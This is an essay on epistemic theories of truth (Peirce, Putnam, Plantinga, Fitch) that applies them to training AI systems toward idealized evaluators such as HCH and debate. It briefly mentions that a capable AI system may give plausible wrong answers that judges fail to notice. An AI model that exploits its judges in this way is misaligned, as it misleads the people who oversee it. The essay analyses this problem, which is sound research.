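# Epistemic Theories of Truth and Idealized Evaluators as AI Training Targets

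## Truth, justified acceptance and what an AI system is trained towards

An epistemic theory of truth holds that for a claim to be true is for it to be accepted or justified under suitable, usually ideal, conditions of inquiry. In the classic version, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) described truth as the opinion on which inquiry would finally settle. A century later, Hilary Putnam (1926–2016) described it as what people would be justified in accepting under ideal conditions, a view he later gave up. Realists about truth reject both accounts and hold that a claim can be true or false regardless of what any inquirer, however well placed, would accept.

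Researchers who train AI systems have come to a similar idea for a practical reason. Much training rewards a system for answers that a judge approves, but on some questions no available judge can tell a right answer from a wrong one. One response is to aim for the answers that an idealized evaluator would accept. This is a judge, person or procedure imagined as having more time, help, evidence or skill than any actual one. A philosopher who explains truth in terms of such an evaluator and a developer who trains a system towards its verdicts both have to specify the evaluator and what information it has. A wrong verdict would be a defect in the developer's training and a counterexample to the philosopher's theory, which implies that the verdict is true.

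### Truth and warrant

Suppose a visitor outside a closed study claims that there is a chair inside. She saw one there yesterday, and the owner has just told her that it is still there. Her claim has warrant, meaning that she has enough justification to accept it, though further information may overturn that justification. But her claim is false if a porter removed the chair at noon. If she had simply guessed, she might have been right without any warrant.

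Whether a claim is warranted depends on who is making it and when. The porter, standing in the same corridor, has warrant for the opposite claim. If the owner rings back to say that he was thinking of another room, the visitor loses some of her warrant even though the furniture has not moved.

We can also ask what the visitor could justify if she opened the door. Putnam used almost this example, which Crispin Wright (2000) quotes in *Truth as Sort of Epistemic*. Putnam says that a very good position for judging whether there is a chair in his study is to be in the study, with the lights on or daylight coming through the window, with sound eyesight and an unconfused mind, free of drugs and hypnosis, and to look. A person in that position would accept that there is a chair if there is one, and not otherwise. So here the claim is true exactly when it could be justified under good conditions,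 whether or not the visitor can justify it from the corridor.

Truth and justified acceptance may not always go together. Claims about chairs are an easy case, because a person can walk up to a chair and look. Putnam later discussed a harder one, the claim that Lizzie Borden, whom a Massachusetts jury acquitted in 1893, killed her parents with an axe. He wrote that it may well be true even though nobody may ever be able to establish it. Someone at the scene could have settled it by looking, but nobody can get there now, and an epistemic theorist has to decide whether that matters.

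### The general schema

Epistemic theories differ a good deal in detail, but most of them fit one pattern:

> P is true if and only if evaluator E, under conditions C, would accept P.

Wright uses a more abstract version, in which one symbol stands for the whole idealization and another for any condition a claim might meet under it, such as being believed by ideally rational and informed thinkers. Splitting the idealization into E and C makes the choices easier to see.

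E may be a single person, a community of investigators, or a procedure that involves people. C covers time, evidence and freedom from error, and a theorist must choose between one set of conditions for every claim and a separate set for each. Acceptance can also vary. It may mean full belief, a verdict that one answer beats another, or a judgment that the evidence makes the claim very likely, and a claim can pass one of these tests while failing another. Peirce's E is the community of investigators, and his C is inquiry carried as far as it will go. Putnam's E can be an ordinary person in a good position. Two proposals from AI research fit the same pattern. In HCH, E is a person who can put questions to copies of themselves. In debate, E is a judge who has heard two AI systems argue opposite answers as well as anyone could.

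The word "would" means that nobody ever has to be in conditions C, just as nobody has to enter the study for there to be a chair in it. "If and only if" combines the claim that E would never accept a falsehood with the claim that E would accept every truth, and either claim could fail without the other. The first is open to doubt because the best-supported theory anyone could ever arrive at might still be false. Lizzie Borden's case gives a reason to doubt the second.

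How much the schema commits someone to depends on how they specify C. If C means "whatever it takes to be right about P", then E is bound to be right about P, and, as Wright points out, even the most extreme realist can accept the schema. A realist can also accept it if E is omniscient, since an omniscient being by definition believes exactly the truths. To get a theory with content, Wright asks for a constructive specification of C, which starts from the ordinary idea of what it takes to judge such a claim well, adds whatever science has found out about sources of error, and never includes "and whatever else is needed". Putnam's list of lights, eyesight and sobriety is a specification of this kind. HCH and debate are also meant to be, since a developer has to build something that approximates them.

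Even a well-specified epistemic theory of truth can be offered as either a definition or a criterion. A definition says what being true amounts to, while a criterion is a test for telling true claims from false ones, as litmus paper identifies acids without explaining what acidity is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019) records an old complaint against offering only a criterion, that nobody can pick out a good test for truth without some prior idea of what truth is. It also records the pragmatists' reply that once someone has explained how people use a concept and recognize its instances, there may be nothing further to explain.

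### What realists and their opponents can agree on

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* (2006) describes realism as the view that the world exists objectively, independently of how people think about or describe it, and that people's thoughts and claims are about that world. On this view, whether a claim is true depends on how the world is. Realism usually comes with bivalence, the principle that every claim is either true or false.

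For contrast, the entry uses verificationism, an epistemic theory it calls somewhat crude, on which being true is just being verifiable in principle. One example is the claim that there is uranium in a region of the universe too distant for anyone to inspect within the universe's expected lifespan. A realist holds that there either is or isn't uranium there, regardless of our distance from it. A verificationist has no reason to maintain that the claim is either true or false, and so gives up bivalence.

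Realists and anti-realists can still share much of their vocabulary. Both can accept that "There is a chair in the study" is true if and only if there is a chair in the study, and likewise for any other claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states that equivalences of this form do not separate the two sides. Talk of facts does not separate them either. Wright (1998), in *Truth*, treats it as a platitude that a true claim corresponds to the facts, or tells it like it is. Such phrases only paraphrase "true", so using them does not commit a person to either side.

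Lynch (2000) reports a dissenting argument by the philosopher William Alston that definitions of truth in terms of justification or warrant are inconsistent with the trivial equivalence. If Alston is right, anyone who defends such a definition has to give up the equivalence, even though it seemed trivial. His argument applies only to definitions, so it would take a separate argument to refute a philosopher who claims that truth and ideal acceptance always coincide but doesn't define one by the other.

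Combining the trivial equivalence with the schema shows where realists and epistemic theorists disagree. If P is true exactly when P, and P is true exactly when E would accept P, then P exactly when E would accept P. This conclusion no longer mentions truth and is simply a claim about things like chairs and killings. It implies, for example, that Lizzie Borden killed her parents if and only if a suitably placed evaluator would accept that she did. A realist may grant that the equivalence holds for many claims because people happen to be well placed to find those things out, but she denies that it has to hold.

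In Wright's account, Putnam worried that the strongest kind of realism makes the link between good inquiry and truth a matter of luck. A theory could pass every test that anyone might use to improve it and still be thoroughly false, with no way for anyone to find out. Putnam did not think this was an intelligible possibility. Realists object that their opponents are no longer talking about truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the fundamental objection to pragmatic theories. It rests on what Peirce called buried secrets, statements that seem to be true or false although nobody can work out which. A theory that cannot allow for them, the objection goes, is a theory of justification rather than truth.

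### Why training needs a judge

In training by reward, the system produces an answer, the answer receives a score called the reward signal, and the training process adjusts the system to make high-scoring answers more likely. The training target is the answer that the developers mean to reward, and the reward signal only stands in for it. The two hardly differ for a sum or a game of Go, where a computer can check the result, but for most questions that people care about, somebody has to judge the answer.

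*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) describes the basic training method. People answer many questions about whether one thing is better or worse than another. A machine-learning model learns to reproduce their judgments, and the AI system then learns to score well according to that model. The judgments cover facts as well as preferences, since people will mark statements such as "rain falls from clouds" as better. The paper warns that a system trained like this might have "no notion of truth separate from what answers humans say are best". It would in effect be using the least demanding instance of the schema, where E is whoever happens to be judging and C is whatever state they judge in.

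People judge badly because they have biases and lack knowledge. Deciding whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice may take detailed knowledge of both medicine and law, and some questions call for more specialisms than any one person has. Other questions, such as how to design the best transit system, take more reasoning than a person can manage. A capable AI system makes judging harder because it may give plausible answers that are wrong in ways a judge will not notice.

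In such cases, according to *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, the right answer is still a meaningful concept even though the person cannot supply it. The paper suggests imagining the same person with their biases pointed out, all the knowledge in the world and as long as they like to think, and aiming at the answer they would give then. Philosophers call that end state reflective equilibrium.

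This closely resembles the schema with its places filled, but the paper uses it to define alignment, meaning that AI systems reliably do what people want, and does not claim to define truth. Similarly, when it discusses debate, it hypothesizes that the best possible play leads to "true, useful answers". If the winning answer were true by definition, there would be no need to call this a hypothesis or propose experiments on it. Debate relies on a judge because there is nothing better to train on for the questions that matter most. The paper notes that if developers had an independent source of truth, they would train on it directly.

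### Two gaps

An idealized evaluator is not available either. Developers can only reward what an actual person, or a model of that person, approves. Two gaps can therefore separate the trained system from the truth. The approximation gap is the difference between what training rewards and what the idealized evaluator would accept. The truth gap is the difference between what the idealized evaluator would accept and what is true.

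A coin flip can show how truth and justified acceptance differ. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* mentions a flip that two debaters can see and the judge cannot, as a question that nobody can usefully debate. Suppose also that the coin is bent, and that the judge has a reliable record of its last thousand tosses, 990 of them tails. This time it has landed heads. One AI debater argues for heads and the other for tails, but neither can show the judge anything about this toss, since a debater can claim to see tails as easily as heads.

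The idealized evaluator here is a judge with unlimited time and perfect reasoning who still cannot see the coin. Going by the record, this judge accepts "tails" with excellent warrant. The judge whom the developers actually hire is in a hurry, ignores the record and sides with the debater who sounds surer, who is arguing for heads. Training therefore rewards "heads" where the idealized judge would accept "tails", and this difference between the two verdicts is the approximation gap. A realist and an epistemic theorist will measure the gap in the same way, and they will agree that more time, better instructions and a more careful judge would shrink it. On this toss, shrinking the gap would move the reward from the right answer, "heads", to the wrong one. Over the next thousand tosses, if the coin goes on as before, the improved judge would be wrong about ten times.

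Suppose the developers have closed the approximation gap completely, so that training rewards "tails". A realist says the system has learned to give a false answer, since the coin is lying heads up. Someone who held an epistemic theory with this judge as E would have to deny that. On that theory, "the coin landed tails" is true because E would accept it, and the truth gap is zero. By the trivial equivalence, it follows that the coin landed tails, even though the two debaters can see it lying heads up.

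No philosopher would defend that theory. The natural repair is to choose a better E, someone who walks over and looks at the coin, as Putnam's observer looks around the study. But then "heads" is true on the epistemic theory as well as the realist one, and the judge who cannot see the coin misses the truth on both. An epistemic theory therefore removes the truth gap from a training proposal only if it uses the same evaluator as the proposal, and it is only as believable as that evaluator is well informed. Peirce's evaluator had all the evidence that endless investigation could bring in.

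## Peirce: truth as the opinion inquiry would settle on

Peirce arrived at his account of truth while trying to explain what it means to call something real. In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), he worked from the rule, now known as the pragmatic maxim, that we fully understand an idea only if we know what practical effects to expect from the thing it stands for. *Charles Peirce's Limit Concept of Truth* (Legg, 2014) illustrates the rule with hardness. A person may recognize a hard table, and even define hardness as the ability to resist pressure, but she understands the idea best when she can predict that the table will hold up her lunch.

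Peirce first defined the real as whatever has its character regardless of what anyone thinks that character is. He then asked what practical effect real things have, and answered that they cause beliefs. He therefore had to explain how true beliefs, which are about real things, differ from false ones. He wrote that a true opinion is one "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate", and that the real is whatever that opinion represents. By "fated" he meant only that something is sure to happen, as we are all fated to die.

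### What brings inquirers together

Peirce's main example is the speed of light. One investigator works from the transits of Venus, another from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, and others use laboratory methods or compare electrical measurements. Their results differ at first, but as each improves his method, the results "move steadily together toward a destined centre". This happens even if the investigators start with opposed views and would prefer different answers, because "a force outside of themselves" carries them along.

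A year earlier, *The Fixation of Belief* had compared four ways of settling on a belief. People can cling to what they already think, accept what an institution dictates, adopt whatever seems most agreeable to reason, or use the method of science. Any of these may produce agreement for a while, but only science appeals to an "external permanency", something that stays as it is whatever people think. In a later example quoted by Legg, Peirce imagines persuading himself, and everyone else who has seen the inkstand on his table, that it is an optical illusion. Sooner or later a camera, a pair of scales or a new witness would force them all to recognize that the inkstand is real.

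Peirce distinguished truth from whatever people agree on. He allowed that human perversity might delay agreement indefinitely, or even lead everyone to accept an arbitrary claim for as long as the human race lasts. That claim would still be false, because another species with the ability and will to investigate would eventually reject it. He used the same point to reconcile his account of truth with his definition of the real. The real depends on what investigation would eventually lead to, but not on what you or I or any finite number of people think.

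### From "will" to "would"

The 1878 statement is a prediction, because investigators who are fated to agree will do so, given enough time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peirce later spoke less of fate. By 1901 he was describing truth as agreement with the "ideal limit towards which endless investigation would tend to bring scientific belief". In 1907 he called it the result "to which sufficient inquiry would ultimately lead". As the philosopher Jeff Kasser notes in a Syndicate symposium on Robert Lane's book *Peirce on Realism and Idealism*, "would" is compatible with "won't", so a conditional claim of this kind can be true even if the inquiry never takes place.

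In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), Peirce denied that there are facts about what would happen in circumstances that never arise. He thought that whether a diamond is hard if nothing ever presses on it was a question about how best to arrange our language. By that standard, there is no fact about what an inquiry that nobody conducts would have found, so he could not then have explained truth as the opinion inquiry would settle on. In the Syndicate symposium, Andrew Howat writes that Peirce's later move to "would" reflects a change in his metaphysics, that the problem of buried secrets was one reason for it, and that most commentators think the account needs it.

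The 1878 passage exists in two wordings. In one, scientists are "fully persuaded" that investigation will settle every question to which they can apply it, and Peirce calls this a "great law". In the other, they have only "a cheerful hope" of this, and Peirce replaces "great law" with "great hope".

Wright doubts that Peirce ever held the view now called the Peircean biconditional, that P is true if and only if inquirers would believe P at a single, all-embracing ideal limit of inquiry. In the 1878 passage, Peirce predicts that inquirers will move towards consensus, which is a different idea. Wright knows of no text in which Peirce unmistakably advocates the biconditional, though he allows that the 1907 wording may come closer. The later texts partly answer this doubt, since in them Peirce explains truth by what inquiry would lead to. But they don't show that he had in mind one state of inquiry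 in which people have settled everything at once. Legg points out that even if each question would eventually get an answer, it doesn't follow that all of them would be answered in a single state, just as everyone having a father doesn't mean that one person is everyone's father. The distinction matters because the single limit runs into logical trouble over claims about inquiry itself, which Putnam's critics and Putnam himself later took up.

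### A definition, a commitment or a limit

Scholars also disagree about what sort of account Peirce was giving. Klemick, in *Of Hopes and Hinges*, argues that it was a definition. His best evidence is a 1901 dictionary entry, in which Peirce says that the truth of "Caesar crossed the Rubicon" consists only in the fact that more research, in archaeology or elsewhere, will make the claim harder and harder to reject, or would if research never stopped. Klemick also cites Peirce's 1905 remark that if opinion on a question would never stop swinging back and forth, the question has no true answer. It would be strange to say this if settled opinion were merely a usual sign of truth. Klemick admits that most scholars disagree with him, and he thinks the theory he finds in Peirce is implausible.

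Cheryl Misak and Christopher Hookway read Peirce as describing what we commit ourselves to when we call a claim true. Anyone who says it is true that Caesar crossed the Rubicon is committed to expecting that further inquiry will support the claim. Misak argues that if we could no longer improve on a belief, there would be no point in refusing to call it true. According to Klemick, Hookway holds that Peirce did not even give a necessary condition for truth, so there may be truths that no inquiry would reach. This reading is easier to defend partly because it is weaker, since a realist also expects her true beliefs to survive inquiry. Klemick replies that the reading doesn't fit what Peirce wrote in 1901 and 1905. That may not trouble Misak much because, as Howat notes, she wants the most defensible version of Peirce and openly sets aside passages that conflict with it.

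Legg takes the word "limit" in its mathematical sense. A calculation of π yields 3.1, then 3.14, then 3.141, and never finishes, but for any margin of error, all results after some stage fall within that margin of π. Peirce used this example himself. A sequence can have a limit without having a last term, so inquiry need not ever stop. Bertrand Russell objected that the last man on earth would be too busy keeping warm to have especially wise opinions, but on Legg's reading Peirce never gave the last man any special authority. Nor does any finite period of agreement guarantee truth. Richard Rorty complained that this puts truth beyond all possible experience, since everyone might hold a belief for any length of time and still have to abandon it later. Peirce accepted that possibility, and said that a person should be ready to dump his "whole cart-load of beliefs" the moment experience goes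 against them.

W. V. O. Quine raised a harder objection, pointing out that "nearer than" is defined for numbers but not for theories. Estimates of the speed of light can get closer together, but it is unclear what distance there could be between two theories of what light is. Misak concedes the point. She says that inquiry can go badly wrong for generations and that Peirce needs it only to produce consensus. Legg keeps the idea of getting nearer and explains it by prediction. If one theory differs from another only by including an extra hypothesis that successfully predicts something new, it is nearer to the truth.

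Her proposal lets us rank some pairs of theories, but it does not show that a series of improvements has a limit, even if each improvement is smaller than the last. The terms of the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... also keep shrinking, but the total eventually passes any given number. Mathematicians can prove that their calculations of π converge, but nobody has a comparable proof for physics or history.

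### Lost facts

Historians have evidence that Caesar crossed the Rubicon, but suppose that no text or other trace bears on how many times he sneezed that day. Philosophers have used many similar examples, including Winston Churchill's sneezes, the number of cakes on a tray at a party years ago and the number of dinosaurs that ever lived.

We would ordinarily say that Caesar sneezed some definite number of times, possibly zero. But if the evidence is permanently lost, there is no number on which investigators would ever agree. If a claim is true only when investigation would lead people to agree on it, then for every number, including zero, it isn't true that he sneezed that many times. "P is true" is trivially equivalent to P, so there is no number of times that he sneezed, which contradicts the ordinary claim that there is one.

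Peirce raised this problem himself in 1878. He replied that it is "unphilosophical" to suppose that a question with a clear meaning would remain unanswered if people investigated it far enough, because nobody can say what a million or a billion more years of science would turn up. He liked to cite the French philosopher Auguste Comte, who said that nobody could ever discover the chemical composition of the stars, shortly before the invention of the spectroscope made it possible.

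But Comte lacked an instrument rather than evidence, since the starlight that carried the information was already reaching him. The worry about Caesar's sneezes is that nothing carries the information any more. Legg defends Peirce by asking how anyone can be sure of this, and it probably is rash to declare any particular fact unrecoverable. But as Klemick points out, Peirce needs a reason to believe that investigation would recover all such facts. The Comte story shows only that we may be wrong about any one of them. We can still be confident that some facts are unrecoverable without knowing which, just as someone who has posted a thousand letters can be confident that some went astray.

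Peirce's 1905 remark suggests the bolder reply that there is no true answer about the sneezes. According to Klemick, Peirce thought it unjustified to infer the general law of excluded middle, on which either a claim or its negation is always true, from what inquirers hope about the particular question they are working on. Wright agrees that a Peircean isn't entitled to assume that every claim is true or false. In the Syndicate symposium, Lane discusses whether Cleopatra's eldest cousin enjoyed the taste of sheep's milk. He explains that saying there is no fact of the matter means in practice that prolonged investigation wouldn't settle the question.

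This reply is consistent, but it makes the past depend on which evidence survives. If Caesar's secretary had recorded three sneezes in a letter that burned in a library fire 500 years later, investigators before the fire would have come to agree on three, but investigators after it could not settle the number. It is hard to believe that the fire changed how often Caesar had sneezed. A Peircean could avoid this conclusion by counting what people would have found if they had investigated before the fire. But if we may move the investigators back to the library, it is hard to see why we may not also move them to Caesar's side, where they could count the sneezes. The account would then depend on where and when the investigators are placed, rather than on how far they carry their inquiry.

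Peirce's most cautious reply was that someone who takes up a question hopes that it has an answer but need not believe that it does. In a 1908 letter to Lady Welby, which Legg quotes, he said he did not claim it was infallibly true that there is any belief a person would come to by inquiring far enough. He claimed only that such a belief "alone is what I call Truth".

Klemick explains how such a hope can be reasonable without evidence. Peirce compared the inquirer to a whist player with three cards left, who plays as though the cards lie in the only way that would let her win the trick she needs. He also used the example of a general who must capture a position or see his country ruined, and so assumes there is some way to capture it. The general will certainly fail if he doesn't act on that assumption, whereas acting as if you will win the lottery doesn't improve your chances. An inquirer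 is more like the general, since she is unlikely to find an answer unless she looks for one. Peirce distinguished this sort of reason from evidence, remarking that however badly he might need $500 in the bank to cover cheques he had written, the need had never affected his balance.

Howat has suggested instead that the link between truth and inquiry is a "hinge", an idea he takes from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A hinge is an assumption so basic that we can neither support it with reasons nor doubt it without doubting almost everything else. Klemick answers that Peirce offered the link as part of what "true" means, and that the only thing inquirers accept without evidence is that there are truths to find. They can keep working, he says, while doubting whether their own question has an answer.

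I think the appeal to hope is convincing as a defence of inquiry, but it concedes more than Peirce's other replies.

The hope gives people a reason to look for an answer, but it doesn't give them reason to think that truth and settled opinion always coincide. It also covers only questions that someone is actually pursuing, and hardly anyone is trying to find out how many times Caesar sneezed. A realist can share the hope without changing her view of truth. Klemick concludes that the defence of inquiry doesn't need an epistemic theory of truth. The commitment reading supports much the same conclusion, since on Hookway's version Caesar may have sneezed three times even though no inquiry would ever show it.

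### One limit or several

Peirce needs all communities of inquirers to converge on the same opinion. Communities differ in where they start, what methods they use and which experiments they do first, so each produces its own sequence of opinions. A sequence of numbers can have at most one limit, but two sequences can have different limits, and the same could be true of two communities' opinions.

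The speed of light example makes agreement look easier to reach than it is, because the investigators already agree on what they are measuring and their results are numbers. Legg reports a statistical argument from the Peirce scholar Skagestad that scientists can, by enlarging their sample, bring the probability that a measured value falls within any chosen margin of error as close to 1 as they like. But this works only if the errors tend to cancel out. If every instrument has the same fault, more measurements will lead everyone to the same wrong number.

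Quine saw no reason to think that, among the systems that fit all the sensory evidence people will ever have, one is scientifically better or simpler than every other. Two communities could hold theories that make the same predictions about everything observable but disagree about what lies behind it. If both follow the sensible rule of keeping their theory unless a rival predicts better, each will keep whichever theory it thought of first, however long it investigates.

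Peirce would answer that the two communities hold one opinion in different words, because his pragmatic maxim implies that two theories have the same meaning if they lead us to expect exactly the same experiences. This answer will satisfy only people who accept his theory of meaning. A realist will say that the communities disagree about what exists, and that at least one of them is wrong.

The maxim doesn't help when one investigation destroys the evidence for another. Suppose unrolling an ancient scroll would reveal its text but ruin the residue on its seal, and testing the residue would show who closed the scroll but ruin the ink. Investigators could learn what the scroll says or who sealed it, but not both. We can't say what sufficient inquiry would lead to here until we know which investigation comes first.

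Legg defends convergence as another hope that guides inquiry. She suggests that people are more likely to make progress if they expect their efforts to converge on a single answer, and that the idea of answering a question presupposes a belief that others could come to share. This gives two laboratories with conflicting results a good reason to keep working instead of each settling for its own result, but it doesn't show that their results would converge.

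If different routes do lead to different opinions, Peirce's wording suggests that none of those opinions is true, since a true opinion is one on which *all* who investigate would agree. That rules out rival truths, but it wrongly implies that people reading the unrolled scroll cannot truly say what it contains, because other investigators might have tested the seal first. If one route is enough, the readers can truly say what the scroll contains, but the two communities with rival theories are both right, even though their theories contradict each other according to the realist. A theorist could also choose the route to suit the claim, unrolling the scroll to judge what it says and testing the seal to judge who closed it, which is roughly what Putnam did.

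## Putnam: truth as acceptability under ideal conditions

Putnam came to an epistemic theory of truth by arguing against a view he called metaphysical realism. He attacked it in *Realism and Reason* (Putnam, 1977), where he said its most important consequence was that truth is "radically non-epistemic". A metaphysical realist has to allow that even a theory that passes every test might be false, because we might all be brains in a vat whose experiences have little to do with reality.

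Putnam's reason for finding this unintelligible concerned how words get their meaning. In a toy version of his argument, the world contains three things that nobody can inspect, one square and two round. Our best theory is that two are square and one is round, so a realist will call it false. But we could pair the theory's words with the three things differently, so that "square" applies to the two round things and "round" to the square one. The theory is then true. Putnam used a theorem of mathematical logic to do the same for a theory of everything. If the theory is consistent and implies that there are infinitely many things, and the world does contain infinitely many, then some way of pairing its words with parts of the world makes all of it true.

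The realist will answer that this pairing is not what the words mean. Putnam asked what could make it the wrong one. It fits every observation, because whenever there seems in every way to be a cow in the field, "there is a cow in the field" is also true under the new pairing. It also makes the whole theory true. The realist may say that "cow" means cows because cows cause us to use the word, but Putnam thought this raised the same problem again, since the realist must then explain what pairs the word "causes" with causation.

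Richard Boyd, Michael Devitt and Clark Glymour replied that causal connection itself ties words to things, whatever we may say about it. David Lewis replied that some ways of grouping things are more natural than others, which would make cows a better candidate for the meaning of "cow" than some odd assortment. If any of them is right, the realist can reject the strange pairing of words with things, and a perfect theory can be false. Button explains in a review of Putnam's *Naturalism, Realism, and Normativity* (2016) that Putnam thought it absurd to conclude that our words have no definite meaning, and argued that his opponents had no way to avoid that conclusion.

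### The frictionless plane

If a perfect theory cannot be false, truth must be connected to what people would be justified in accepting. It can't be what they are justified in accepting now, since that changes as evidence comes in. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam therefore called truth "an idealization of rational acceptability". He compared it to the frictionless planes of physics, which don't exist but help physicists describe how actual surfaces behave. In the same way, he said, we talk as if there were ideal conditions for finding things out, and we call a claim true if it would be justified under them.

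Putnam meant acceptability under ideal conditions as an informal explanation of truth, not a definition. He summed it up in two ideas. The first is that a claim's truth depends on whether someone could justify it, not on whether anyone can justify it here and now. The second is that we expect truth to be stable, so the claims that ideal conditions would justify shouldn't keep changing.

The comparison with physics is of limited help because a physicist can tell roughly how far she is from the ideal case. She can measure friction and watch a block slide further as she polishes the surface. Putnam admitted that inquirers have no such measure. They cannot reach ideal conditions or even be certain that they have come close enough. Wright points out that this would be awkward for anyone who thinks that one set of ideal conditions would reveal every truth. If people could be in those conditions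 without realizing it, then "we are in ideal conditions" would be a truth that those conditions had failed to reveal.

### One set of conditions or many

Many readers assumed that Putnam's ideal conditions were the same as Peirce's finished science, a single set of conditions good for judging every claim at once. Putnam (1990), in *Realism with a Human Face*, replied that he had never believed in such conditions, and that it had not occurred to him to warn readers against the idea.

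Putnam gave a logical reason for rejecting it, which applies to any claim that is either true or false, such as that a particular pebble on the far side of the Moon weighs more than ten grams. If inquirers at the limit of inquiry establish that nobody will ever find out whether the pebble weighs more than ten grams, they cannot also establish whether it does, though one of the two answers is true. Putnam added that quantum mechanics seems to supply more interesting cases, in which verifying one claim rules out verifying another.

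His alternative was the visitor who walks into the study and looks for the chair. He suggested dropping the word "ideal", since all he needed was that some positions are better than others for judging a given claim. Where the Peircean biconditional asks what inquirers would believe at a single ideal limit, the version that Wright names after Putnam takes each claim separately:

> Putnamian biconditional: P is true if and only if people would believe P under conditions good enough for judging P in particular.

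The scroll and its seal are no problem for the Putnamian version, because people can judge what the scroll says after unrolling it, or who sealed it after testing the residue, without ever having to do both. However, Wright thinks that Putnam's logical reason for rejecting the Peircean version fails, because it works only if the claim about the pebble has to be either true or false, and a Peircean need not agree that it does. Wright is correct, but this defence commits the Peircean to the bold reply about Caesar's sneezes, which implies that there may be no fact about what the pebble weighs.

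Putnam also said that we can't describe good conditions for judging a claim without using the same kind of language as the claim itself. To describe a good position for judging whether there is a chair in a study, we have to mention the study, the lights and our eyes. For claims in quantum mechanics we need the language of quantum mechanics, and for ethical claims we need moral language. So he wasn't trying to reduce talk of chairs to talk of experiences.

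Putnam also allowed for some claims that nobody will ever verify. We may never be able to check whether there was a dinosaur in North America less than a million years ago, but we can imagine how somebody could have. He contrasted this with the claim that numbers "really" exist, because he thought we can't imagine how any creature with reason and senses could check that under any conditions. He was willing to be corrected by anyone with a convincing method for settling such questions, and he thought this openness distinguished him from the positivists, who limited verification to mathematical deduction and scientific experiment.

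By 1990 Putnam's official position had become rather vague. He denied only that we have a notion of truth that "totally outruns the possibility of justification". Wright thinks the vagueness was deliberate and suspects that Putnam was not satisfied with either biconditional. If so, he had good reason, because both have logical problems.

### Plantinga's argument

In 1982 Alvin Plantinga argued that anyone who explains truth by what people would believe under ideal conditions must conclude that conditions are already ideal. In Wright's simplified version, let C be the claim that conditions are ideal. The Peircean biconditional applies to every claim, so it applies to C.

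1. C is true if and only if, were C true, inquirers would believe C. Since this is part of an account of what truth is, it holds in every possible situation.
2. Take any possible situation in which C is true. By step 1, inquirers in that situation would believe C if C were true. C is true there, so they do believe it.
3. So inquirers believe C in every possible situation in which C is true.
4. Therefore, if C were true, inquirers would believe C.
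5. Step 4 is the right-hand side of step 1. So C is true, and conditions are ideal.

An everyday example makes the mistake easier to see. Suppose someone says that the referee is on the pitch if and only if the crowd would see him there if he were on it. On a day with no match, when the referee is at home, it is still true that the crowd would see him if he were on the pitch, so the rule wrongly implies that he is there. The conditional only describes what would happen if he were on the pitch, so it can't establish whether he is.

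According to *Anti-realism, Theism and the Conditional Fallacy* (Brogaard and Salerno, 2005), Plantinga used the further principle that whatever is necessary is necessarily necessary to show that conditions must be ideal in every possible situation. Ideal conditions include an ideally placed thinker, and no human being exists necessarily, so he concluded that the only sensible way to hold an epistemic theory of truth is to believe in God.

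A theorist could keep only half of the biconditional, claiming that people would believe every truth under ideal conditions without claiming that everything they would believe is true. This blocks step 5, which infers a truth from what inquirers would believe. But it also allows a perfect theory to be false, which Putnam set out to exclude.

The Putnamian biconditional looks more promising. Brogaard and Salerno point out that Plantinga's argument depends on one set of conditions being good for judging every claim, including the claim that those conditions obtain. We can't take that for granted if each claim has its own conditions. Wright answers that the argument needs only one case where the conditions a claim describes are also the best ones for judging it, and that Putnam's own example may provide one. You are probably best placed to judge whether you are in the study with the lights on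 and a clear head when you actually are.

Brogaard and Salerno then settle the matter with the claim that conditions are good enough for judging something or other. Anyone well placed to judge this claim is well placed to judge something, so good conditions for judging it guarantee that it is true. Plantinga's steps need only this guarantee to show that the claim is true. The conclusion is harmless in itself, since people are well placed to judge plenty of things, but the argument uses no fact about people. If the Putnamian biconditional is a necessary truth, it also holds for a universe containing only gas, and it implies that somebody there is well placed to judge something. A universe without thinkers would therefore be impossible.

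A defender might say that only sentences are true or false, and that without thinkers there are no sentences. Brogaard and Salerno reply that the conclusion is stronger than this, because it rules out any universe without thinkers, even one where there are facts but nobody to state them. They also consider giving up the principle that every claim or its negation is true, but this wouldn't help because their version of the argument doesn't use it.

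### Claims that judging would change

Wright gives a simpler case, the claim that conditions will never be ideal. Most people would accept this claim, including Putnam, who thought ideal conditions were unattainable. According to the Peircean biconditional, it is true if and only if inquirers in ideal conditions would believe it. But they would be wrong to believe it, because their own conditions would be ideal. So the biconditional implies that either the claim is false, and conditions will be ideal at some time, or inquirers in ideal conditions would believe a falsehood.

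Philosophers call this the conditional fallacy. The mistake is to equate a plain claim with a claim about what would happen under some condition, when bringing about that condition could change whether the plain claim is true. Suppose we say that a room is dark if and only if someone who switched on the light and looked would believe that it was dark. She would see a well-lit room even if the room is dark now. The same problem arises for "nobody is in the room" if someone has to go in to check.

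These two examples are not serious problems for the Putnamian biconditional, because it lets the conditions vary with the claim. She can open the door without touching the switch, or look through the window to check that nobody is there. But for some claims no choice of conditions will help, because judging them properly would always make them false.

### Fitch's paradox

Suppose a cook empties a salt shaker into a pan before anyone has counted the grains. The number of grains was either even or odd. Say it was even. Then this claim is true: the number was even, and no one will ever rationally believe that it was. Someone might guess, but a guess isn't a rational belief. There must be countless truths of this kind, many of which anyone could have discovered with a little trouble.

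Wright uses such claims, which all have the form "Q, and no one will ever rationally believe Q", to show what is wrong with the Putnamian biconditional. If someone under good conditions rationally believed the whole claim, she would rationally believe Q, which would make the second half false. But on Putnam's theory people under good conditions don't believe falsehoods. So nobody under good conditions would believe the whole claim, and the biconditional implies that it is not true. This holds whatever Q is, so the theory implies that for every truth, including the one about the salt, somebody will at some time rationally believe it.

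The logician Frederic Fitch published the original version in 1963, using knowledge instead of belief. Dabay (2016), in *Knowability, the end of inquiry, and epistemic hope*, presents it starting from the assumption that all truths are knowable. Kp stands for "someone at some time knows p".

1. Suppose someone knows that (p and not Kp).
2. Anyone who knows two things together knows each of them. So someone knows p, and someone knows that not Kp.
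3. People know only what is true. So Kp and not Kp, which is a contradiction.
4. It is therefore impossible to know that (p and not Kp).
5. If all truths are knowable, it follows that (p and not Kp) is never true.
6. So if p is true, someone at some time knows it.

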